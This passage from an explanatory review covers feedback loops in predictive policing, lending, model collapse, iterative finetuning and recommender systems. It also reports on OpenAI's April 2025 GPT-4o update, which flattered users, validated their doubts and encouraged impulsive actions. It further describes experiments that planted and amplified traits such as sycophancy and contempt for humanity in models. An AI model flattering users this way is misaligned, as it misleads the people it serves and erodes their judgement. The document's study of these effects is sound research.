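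The strongest evidence against a racial effect comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests made during the trial. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet on a side. The trial randomly assigned each day's choice of boxes to an algorithm or a human crime analyst, and officers didn't know which had made it.

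The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (*p* = 0.70) or inside the boxes (*p* = 0.40). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of map had no effect. Total arrests in each division were also about the same on both kinds of day.

Police made 326 arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days and 169 on analyst days, after an adjustment for an unequal number of days in one division. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithm's better choice of locations, since its boxes also contained two to three times as many reported crimes. On algorithm days, arrests per crime were lower in one division and about the same in the other two.

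The test inside the boxes could easily have missed a moderate racial effect, because there were fewer than 500 arrests. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. This difference is small enough to be chance, but the trial can't rule out a real effect. The number of arrests of Black people can also rise sharply even if their share of all arrests stays the same. Across the three divisions, arrests of Black people inside the boxes rose from 82 to 182.

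The trial also provides little evidence about long-run feedback. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, using crimes reported to the police instead of arrests. The urn model predicts little distortion for such crimes. The algorithm and the analysts also alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion in the records could have affected both. If both were equally biased, comparing them would show no difference.

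Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol and served as its directors. They limit their conclusion to the system they tested, and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a model forecasts discretionary crimes or arrests instead. *Jabri CV* summarises a less reassuring study of patrol boxes, crimes and arrests in a large urban jurisdiction. The study found that algorithm-directed patrols reduced serious crime but had disproportionate racial effects on arrests, including arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion.

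Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. *What Works in American Policing*, a review by the US think tank R Street Institute, reports that standalone predictive policing products have largely receded and companies now build prediction into broader police technology.

### Hot-spot policing in Baltimore

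Police departments that give up predictive software still have to decide where to send patrols. Many use hot-spot policing, which directs officers to places with a high density of recorded crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's crime records to compare PredPol's predictive method with hot-spot maps based on either the past month or at least a year of data.

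Each simulation covered 300 days and used real crimes from 2019. Each day, the model allocated 40 or 400 officers. A crime in a neighbourhood with *k* officers had a 1 − 0.5ᵏ chance of detection, so one officer detected half the crimes and three detected 87.5%. The next day's model received the detected crimes and, in half the settings, also a random 40% of all crimes to represent residents' reports. The researchers tested eight settings, with either all crime types or only aggravated assaults, and ran each 20 times.

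PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap in police allocation between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings, or six when the researchers took crime levels into account. But PredPol's allocations became less fair over time in more settings than those of the hot-spot maps:

| Measure that worsened over time | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, one year |
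|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 settings | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

PredPol's advantage might therefore disappear in a longer simulation. Where a racial gap narrowed, the model had first favoured one group of neighbourhoods and was moving towards the other. Semsar and colleagues warn that such a gap could close, then reopen in the opposite direction. The urn model's steady growth assumes constant crime rates, whereas in this simulation a run of reported crimes in a new place could redirect patrols.

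The direction of PredPol's bias depended on which crimes the data included. It shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when given only aggravated assaults, and towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when given all crime types. With all crime types, the places it most often over-policed included majority-white areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

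These results depend heavily on treating Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes. If police had recorded minor offences more thoroughly in Black neighbourhoods, heavy patrols there would look proportionate in the simulation. The simulation also used the same reporting rate everywhere and didn't include any deterrent effect from patrols. The results do show that replacing PredPol with a simple crime map wouldn't remove the loop, because the map uses the same records.

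Semsar and colleagues also discuss a 2022 experiment in which Chapman and colleagues simulated crimes uniformly at random and sent police to the ten areas that PredPol's method ranked highest. Hot spots formed within 48 simulated days, although no area was more dangerous than another. When the researchers removed the feedback, no hot spots formed.

### Lending and hiring

Ensign and colleagues point out that other decisions work the same way. Like Ana's lender, an employer sees results only for the people it selected, and a court sees reoffending only among the people it released.

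However, these systems may not produce runaway feedback as the urn model does. The urn model counts incidents, so more patrols produce a higher estimate of crime. A lender usually estimates the proportion of loans that people repay, and making more loans to a group doesn't in itself raise that proportion.

But a lender can correct some errors much more easily than others. Ana's lender requires an estimated 80% chance of repayment. If its model estimates 84% for a group whose true rate is 74%, the lender approves them, sees the defaults and lowers its estimate. If the model estimates 74% for a group whose true rate is 84%, the lender refuses them all and records nothing that would reveal the mistake. Similarly, an employer soon notices a bad hire but may never find out that it rejected a good candidate.

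A lender may be able to get outside information, much as police get reports from residents. If another bank lends to Ana and she repays, her credit file will show it. Employers rarely have a similar record of how the people they rejected performed elsewhere.

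## Retraining models on their own text and on user ratings

A lender's model affects which loans appear in the records, but borrowers still determine whether those loans are repaid. A language model can influence its successors more directly because it can write the text they learn from. Developers collect some of this text from the web by accident and generate some on purpose. They also train models on users' ratings of earlier answers. A flaw in one version could pass to the next through the text or the ratings and grow, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how often this happens.

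### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes what can happen when each generation of models learns from data that the previous one generated. In early model collapse, the models lose information about rare cases. In late model collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and varies much less.

One cause is chance, which *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates with a fair die. If someone rolls the die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those ten rolls, it can never land on 2 again. A given number fails to come up in ten rolls about 16% of the time.

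A rare category of text can disappear in the same way. Suppose a model learns from 100 biographies, two of which describe beekeepers. It learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new biographies, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the new biographies describes a beekeeper is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. The chance that exactly one does is 27%, and in that case the following round has a 37% chance of producing none. Once the count reaches zero, it stays there, because later models have no examples to learn from.

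Shumailov and colleagues show that if this continues, every category but one eventually disappears. A category's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so beekeepers have a 2% chance of becoming the only profession left and a 98% chance of vanishing. Their average share over many repetitions stays at 2%, so the process doesn't favour any group, but a category that disappears can't return, and rare categories usually go first. Larger samples slow the process considerably. With 200 beekeepers among 10,000 biographies, the chance of losing them all in one round is practically zero.

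Models also make errors that more data would not remove. A model may be too simple to represent the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or the training procedure may not find the best fit. The method of generating text can add another error. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that common methods favour likely sequences, so they would produce too many typical cases even from a perfect model. For example, a program that always chose the most likely profession would leave out beekeepers from the first round.

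Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured its perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts each word of a text from the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *P*(*word*ᵢ | *earlier words*))

Training on the real articles reduced OPT-125m's perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words. The researchers then trained each new generation of the model on text from the previous one. With no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they included a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

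In one example, the prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model trained on generated text continued with "St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires", and the fifth wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing words at random. This probably made the decline worse.

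### Keeping the original data

In the beekeeper example, each model's output replaces the earlier data, but developers usually keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares adding to the data with replacing it.

Researchers trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new set of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, every kind of model got worse at predicting held-out stories, and after eight rounds one produced words such as "possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones instead, the models' error stayed the same or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the original data, not of keeping human-written data in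 particular.

A simpler case shows why this works. Suppose each model fits a straight-line relationship to *T* examples with *d* inputs, and the outcomes contain random noise with variance *σ*². If each model's predictions, with new noise added, replace the training data for the next, the expected error after *n* rounds is

*C* × *n*, where *C* = *σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

Each round adds as much error as the one before. If the data accumulate instead, the error is

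*C* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The total squared error added across all rounds never exceeds *C* × π²/6, or about 1.64*C*. The examples from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set when they arrive, so their noise moves the model 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error.

Accumulation also makes the training set larger, which alone could explain the benefit. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a training set that grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output. The error then grows more slowly than with simple replacement, but still without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of *C*.

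| Training data | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed size | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing size | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all later output | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The language models followed the same pattern, and larger sets of purely synthetic stories only slowed the decline.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated images of faces. Its error still rose slowly. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. A small average error can therefore hide the loss of rare details. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data.

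*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) identifies a second remedy in earlier research, adding new real data in every round. An archive of old data is enough for the first remedy, but the second requires developers to know which new text was written by people, which is one reason to label synthetic text.

### Concentration when people follow suggestions

New human data may also become scarcer as people let AI choose for them, for example by leaving autoplay on. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a platform that retrains its recommendation model on both users' own choices and those they left to an AI agent.

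For a given situation, such as a user who has just finished a crime series, let *N* be the number of choices users made themselves and *α* the share of all choices that the agent made. The agent draws its choices from the previous model's recommendations, and the retrained model reproduces the frequencies in the combined data. If *p*ₖ is the probability of recommending item *k*, the concentration of the recommendations is

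*S* = Σ *p*ₖ²

The concentration *S* is the chance that two independent recommendations are the same. It is 0.2 when five films are equally likely and 1 when the model always recommends the same film. Han and colleagues prove that the expected value of *S* rises with every round of retraining unless one item already gets every recommendation.

The increase can be very small, however. Their proof also gives the level that concentration approaches, where *S*₀ is its original value:

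*S*∞ = [(1 + 2*α*)/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)(1 + *α*)*S*₀] / [1 + (1 + 1/*N*)*α*]

Suppose users were equally likely to choose any of five films, and the agent now makes half of the choices. With 100 human choices, concentration rises from 0.2 to 0.208 after the first round of training and eventually to 0.211. With only 10, it rises to 0.28 after the first round and eventually to 0.303. Concentration therefore increases much more in niche situations, where there are few human choices, than in common ones.

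The steady rise also depends on using the same human choices in every round. The paper describes them as fresh, but its proof reuses one set throughout. If the platform collected 100 new human choices each round, a similar calculation would give a concentration of 0.208 after the first round and about 0.205 in the long run. Recommendations would still be slightly more concentrated than users' own choices, but the concentration would not rise with every round.

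As with the beekeepers, no film gains on average in this model, and chance determines which films end up gaining. An agent that always chose the top recommendation would concentrate choices much faster, and always in favour of films already ahead.

### A limit on how far bias can grow

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied errors that have a consistent direction. Suppose two thirds of the women in a set of healthcare photos are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A model trained to maximize accuracy will label them all "nurse" and be right 67% of the time. If users post photos with these labels and developers collect them for retraining, the next dataset will contain too many photos labeled "nurse".

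A model that labelled a random two thirds of the photos "nurse" would be right only 56% of the time, but it would preserve the original proportions. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's outputs is within a small amount, *δ*, of the bias in its training data. In this example, the bias could be the share of women labelled as nurses.

In each round, people label *m* new examples and the model labels *k*, and developers add both to the existing data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias can never differ from the original bias by more than

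((*m* + *k*)/*m*) × *δ*

The long-run case shows where this comes from. Let *b* be the model's excess bias once it has stopped changing. The examples people label have no excess bias, so the excess in the combined data is *b* multiplied by the model's share of the labels, *k*/(*m* + *k*). The next model can add at most *δ* to this:

*b* ≤ (*k*/(*m* + *k*)) × *b* + *δ*

Solving for *b* gives the bound. If *δ* is 2 percentage points and the model labels half of the new examples, the excess bias cannot exceed 4 points. If it labels 80%, the limit is 10 points, and if it labels all of them, there is no limit. The bound also assumes that *δ* doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

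Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on three tasks. In one, half the images in the dataset showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.3 points when the model supplied half the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset was growing, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase in bias.

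In the second task, the model described photos of activities such as cooking. In activities where women made up 60% to 80% of the people in the dataset, their average share was 70%, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% or 97%, depending on what share of the new labels came from the model. Most of the bias therefore came from ordinary training, before any feedback. The model similarly exaggerated the share of men in activities where men were the majority. With an initial error of 20 points, the bound allowed more than 100%, so it gave no useful protection.

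The third task was completing sentences with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When the program drew words at random from the likely ones, the average number of quotation marks in a completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the bound allowed. The researchers had estimated *δ* from the first model's error alone, and beam search was not guaranteed to stay calibrated as the data changed.

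Amplification can also make outputs less harmful. With beam search, the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, because the first model was less toxic than its training data. The loop widened the initial difference between the model and the data, whether that difference was toward more or less toxicity.

### Testing for fairness collapse

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, propose that retraining a language model on its own text increases social bias before the model's general performance clearly declines. If so, an operator who monitored only the usual performance measures would notice the added bias too late.

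The researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 English biographies divided equally among 28 professions. They trained the model on these human-written biographies, then had it write new ones. In the seeded version, the model received the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of the average biography was synthetic. In the few-shot version, it read three real examples and then wrote whole biographies. Five times, the researchers trained the same model on the new biographies, discarded them, and had the updated model write another set.

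To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the person's profession and one alternative, such as nurse or physician. For each profession *c*, they compared the share of men that the model classified correctly, *M*ₖ with *k* = *c*, with the same share for women, *W*ₖ. The equal-opportunity gap combines the differences:

gap = √((1/28) × Σ (*M*ₖ − *W*ₖ)²)

Squaring prevents a disadvantage for men in one profession from cancelling out a disadvantage for women in another. The table also shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 25%. For comparison, the researchers trained another model repeatedly on the original human biographies.

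| Round | Seeded: perplexity | Seeded: MMLU | Seeded: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Human text only: MMLU | Human text only: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.07 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 13.60 | 41.97 | 15.84 | 40.55 | 16.36 | 40.31 | 12.57 |
| 2 | 12.83 | 39.54 | 15.37 | 38.80 | 18.82 | 38.19 | 11.31 |
| 3 | 12.07 | 35.54 | 15.90 | 29.23 | 15.64 | 36.29 | 12.44 |
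| 4 | 11.47 | 33.82 | 20.37 | 26.85 | 13.93 | 34.57 | 12.57 |
| 5 | 10.55 | 32.08 | 19.38 | 24.63 | 13.45 | – | – |

In the seeded run, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 percentage points while perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55. The researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training data, so the improvement shows that the model fitted those biographies more closely but may not mean that it got better at predicting text in general.

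The MMLU results are less dramatic. The first round fits the claim, since the gap rose by 2.7 points and MMLU scores hardly changed. By the third round, however, MMLU scores had fallen by 6.6 points, while the gap was almost the same as after the first. The gap grew most in the fourth round, after about two thirds of the decline in MMLU scores had already happened.

The few-shot run fits the claim only at the start. The model's gap peaked in round two, then returned almost to its original level as its MMLU score fell to chance. The smaller gap doesn't mean that the model had become fair, because a failing model that gives nearly everyone the same answer also has a small gap between men and women.

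The run on human text is better evidence that synthetic biographies increased bias. Over four rounds, its MMLU score fell almost as much as the seeded run's, so repeated training on a narrow set of biographies probably caused most of that decline. But the gap in the human-text run stayed between 11 and 13 points.

Proskurina and colleagues also ran versions that restarted from the same earlier model in every round and passed on only the synthetic text. Bias increased in these versions too, but general performance suffered less. In the seeded version, the gap reached 17.51 after one round with no loss in MMLU. In round four of the few-shot version, the model chose the right profession more often than at the start, yet the gap was 19.66. These results support the claim better than the main run does.

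The measurements are noisy, however. In three consecutive rounds of the main seeded run, the difference for physicians went from 5 to 44 to 12 points. Other tests also disagreed with each other. SoFA, a measure of gender stereotypes, doubled over the five rounds, while the share of sentence pairs in which the model favoured the stereotypical version fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

### Planted traits that persisted or faded

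In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) looked for amplification in a wider range of behaviour. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers first trained models to show one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trait's strength out of 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

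In one set of experiments, models wrote free-form documents, and each round restarted from the original model. Only 12 of 270 trials (4.4%) amplified a trait. In the others, the trait persisted, decayed, or increased too little to count as amplification. Small changes could reverse the result. For example, some traits grew stronger when each round used 30 documents but not when it used 50.

Training on answers to users' questions gave similar results. With 24 initial examples, superstitious optimism grew to nearly the maximum score, but with 26 it almost disappeared. The researchers repeated four of the amplified runs with different random choices. When they started from the same model with the trait, sycophancy grew again in 5 of 10 attempts and superstitious optimism in none. When they also retrained that starting model, the amplification never recurred in these cases.

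Strong amplification usually damaged the model as well. The most superstitious one answered mainly in lucky emojis, which a developer would notice immediately.

Preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) gave different results. In DPO, developers give a model pairs of answers and train it to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones, to simulate users who always prefer the newer version. When each round continued from the previous model, traits grew stronger under a wide range of settings. The answers mostly remained coherent, but their sentences became very short.

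This happens because preference training pushes a model away from the rejected answers, while ordinary training only has it copy examples. DPO includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, but here the reference was the model at the start of each round. The penalty therefore limited the change within each round, but the changes could still add up across rounds. When the researchers restarted every round from the original model, amplification mostly disappeared. In the one exception, the trait stopped growing after the second round.

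### Why the two studies differ

Proskurina and colleagues measured a bias that the model already had, using biographies in which gender and profession repeatedly appear together. Roe and colleagues planted a trait and asked general questions about subjects such as work and health. They also used far less text per round, usually a few dozen to 1,000 examples.

The studies also set different standards for amplification. Proskurina and colleagues treat an increase of a few percentage points as important, while Roe and colleagues ignored anything below 15 points on their scale. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the 15-point cutoff could easily have excluded small increases like those in the biography study.

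Continuing from the previous model instead of restarting explains only part of the difference, since the gap also grew in the biography runs that restarted. In the seeded version, though, the gap was 17.51 points after one round and 17.92 after five. It rose once and then fluctuated without a clear trend, which is close to what Roe and colleagues mean by idempotent. Synthetic text may therefore introduce a lasting bias without making it worse every round.

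Both studies are far smaller in scale than a commercial system. Roe and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to large-scale training, and they did not test preferences from real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial case involving real users' ratings occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

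OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

The weights given to the signals can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.74. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.70.

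OpenAI believes something similar happened. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B tests could hardly have shown whether the testers were right, because they relied on much the same kind of user approval that had helped to cause the sycophancy.

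OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the model was clearly not behaving as intended. That night, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before a release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking one, even when A/B tests look good.

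Roe and colleagues identify sycophancy as a likely candidate for amplification because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. The GPT-4o case supports the first part of their argument, that users' ratings can push a model towards flattery, but it doesn't show a repeating loop. That would require users to rate the more flattering model, and training on those ratings to make the next version even more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the model within days and returned to the earlier version.

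A single update can also go wrong without a feedback loop. If users have always preferred agreeable answers, giving their ratings more weight would have made OpenAI's model more sycophantic even if another company's model had written the answers they rated. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account can't establish how much the ratings contributed.

Whether such an effect would compound may depend on the model each update starts from. OpenAI says it usually starts from a pre-trained base model that has not yet been trained on ratings. Similar restarts mostly prevented amplification in Roe and colleagues' experiments. But some of the example answers OpenAI trains on come from existing models, and ratings of earlier versions can also carry over. To detect a loop, a developer would have to measure sycophancy the same way across several successive updates and compare the results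 with those of a version trained without the ratings.

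## When a model's outputs change its users

Users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but a model can also change its users. A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and made them trust and prefer the AI more. If those people then rated the next model, their ratings might reward flattery even more. *Human-AI coevolution* (2025) describes a loop of this kind, in which users' choices shape training data, which in turn shapes users' later preferences, and calls it understudied.

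### Three effects behind a click

A recommender system, the software that chooses what appears in a news feed or a list of suggested videos, always affects what people see. It can also affect what they click without changing their tastes, for example by placing one video above another. It may also change what they like, believe or decide, including away from the platform.

Suppose Ben clicked on two football videos a week in January and eight a week in June. An analyst who sees only his clicks can't tell why they increased. The platform may have shown him four times as many football videos, or it may have shown him the same number but moved them to the top of the page. Or Ben may have become a football fan.

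Researchers could test the first explanation with a record of what the platform showed Ben and in what position. Testing the second requires randomly varying the videos' positions, because otherwise the videos at the top are the ones the model already expected him to like. Even a change in his click rate at a fixed position doesn't prove that his tastes have changed, because, as Han and colleagues point out, choices also depend on things platforms don't record, such as mood. Researchers usually can't tell whether someone's beliefs have changed without asking them.

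### The recommender loop in simulation

The loop has four steps:

1. **Ranking:** The model scores the available items for each user and sorts them.
2. **Exposure:** The user sees the items near the top and few of the others.
3. **Clicks:** The user chooses among the items they noticed.
4. **Retraining:** The platform adds the clicks to its data and trains the model again, which changes the next ranking.

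Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with users whose tastes never change. Any change in their behaviour therefore comes from what the system shows them and where. Each user picks the item with the highest value of

*n*^(−0.8) × *P*

where *n* is the item's position in the list and *P* is how much the user expects to enjoy it, from 0 to 1. Suppose the first item has a *P* of 0.5 and a better one has a *P* of 0.9. In second place, the better item scores 0.52 and wins. In third place, it scores 0.37 and loses to the first item's 0.5. The platform then records a click on the worse item and treats it as evidence of what the user likes.

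The simulated platform had 100 users and gained ten new items each round. It ran for ten rounds without a recommender, then for 90 rounds with one, retraining it each round. The researchers compared four common recommendation methods with random recommendations and with an "ideal" system based on every user's true tastes. They repeated each simulation ten times.

To measure how alike users' behaviour became, the study paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated their Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. If two people each watched ten films and four were the same, they watched 16 different films between them, so their index is 4/16, or 0.25.

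With repeated retraining, all four methods made paired users' behaviour more alike than the ideal system did, without increasing their enjoyment. The users who got the least enjoyment tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like their partner's. When the researchers trained each method only once, behaviour became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level, which suggests that the repeated retraining mattered.

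However, the result depends on how the pairs are chosen. Chaney and colleagues paired users by the model's current estimate of their tastes. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues rebuilt the simulation in *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), they at first paired users by their true tastes. That difference, one line among hundreds in the code, reversed part of the conclusion. When users were paired by true tastes, two of the common methods, matrix factorisation and content filtering, made them less alike than the ideal system did. This is unlikely to be chance, since the group ran 400 trials for each method (*T-RECS*, 2021).

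A recommender gives similar lists to users it rates as similar, so the lists of users paired by its own estimates will tend to overlap. Users paired by their true tastes can overlap too little if the model fails to detect that they like the same things. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which doesn't rely on the model's estimates, and still found more similarity than under the ideal system. Their evidence that recommenders make the whole population more alike is therefore stronger than their evidence about similar users.

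Winecoff and colleagues describe another simulation, by Aridor and colleagues, in which recommendations kept individual users from narrowing their own choices but made different users' choices more alike. For example, each person might watch a wider range of films, but everyone would watch the same range. A general claim about "filter bubbles" can therefore be misleading.

### Changed tastes and changed clicks

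In the individual loop that Pagan and colleagues simulated, a user's new interest *θ* is a weighted average of the old interest and the recommendation *d*, which is 1 if the system shows the item and 0 if it doesn't:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *a*) × *θ*ₜ + *a* × *d*

Suppose *a* is 0.1, and the system shows the item to anyone with an interest above 0.5. Two users start with interests of 0.55 and 0.45. After ten rounds they are at 0.84 and 0.16, and the gap between them has grown from 0.10 to 0.69. The two groups in the researchers' simulation drifted apart in the same way, starting from average interests of 0.7 and 0.3.

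In the outcome loop, users' interests stay fixed, but recommending an item raises the probability of a click by about 20 percentage points, and not recommending it lowers the probability by the same amount. The model counts these clicks as interest, so some users keep getting items they don't care about because they clicked on similar ones before.

As with Ana's credit score, the records alone don't show which loop is operating. Correcting the model would fix the second loop but would not restore the interests that changed in the first loop. Measuring the size of either effect requires experiments with people.

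### Feed experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

Around the 2020 US election, academics and Meta ran several experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed, newest posts first, for three months. The samples included over 23,000 Facebook users and over 21,000 Instagram users.

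People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw much more political content and content from untrustworthy sources. But the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation, knowledge or other main attitudes.

Nyhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). They reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users, also for three months. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. Their attitudes did not change measurably on any of eight measures, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

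These results are strong evidence against large, quick effects on beliefs, but three months is short compared with the years that many participants had already spent on the platforms. Meta had also introduced emergency measures around the election. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that the measures reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the standard feed, so the comparison may not reflect how the algorithm normally works.

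Two later experiments on X did change attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Some people saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and others saw more. Feelings towards the other party became warmer in the first group and colder in the second, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers directly changed how much of this content people saw, so the result shows that a feed can affect feelings, but not that X's own ranking was doing so.

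*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly affected users' party identification or their hostility to the other side.

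Switching the algorithm on may have had a different effect from switching it off because of the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch to a chronological feed. This could also help explain why turning off Meta's algorithms changed so little, since most participants had used them for years. The new follows are a clear example of a system changing its own later inputs through its users, although the experiment didn't measure how X's model responded to them.

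### Separating YouTube's recommendations from users' choices

People who watch extreme videos on YouTube receive extreme recommendations, but that could be because the system led them to those videos or because it responded to what they wanted. To separate these explanations, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts that first watched the same videos as real users (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2024). Some accounts then kept copying the user's choices, while others used a fixed rule to choose only from YouTube's recommendations.

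On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than those that copied the user. The difference was largest for heavy viewers of partisan content. When an account switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 views. This suggests that users' own preferences drove most of the partisan viewing. The audit covers YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, so it can't show what happened before then. And since automated accounts have no beliefs, it can't show whether earlier recommendations had shaped the users' preferences.

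Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on beliefs directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used a site that resembled YouTube, with either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Over the short period studied, the slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. The Meta experiments showed a similar pattern.

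### How people learned a model's bias

Political opinions may be unusually hard to change. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied quick judgements that people have less reason to defend. They showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

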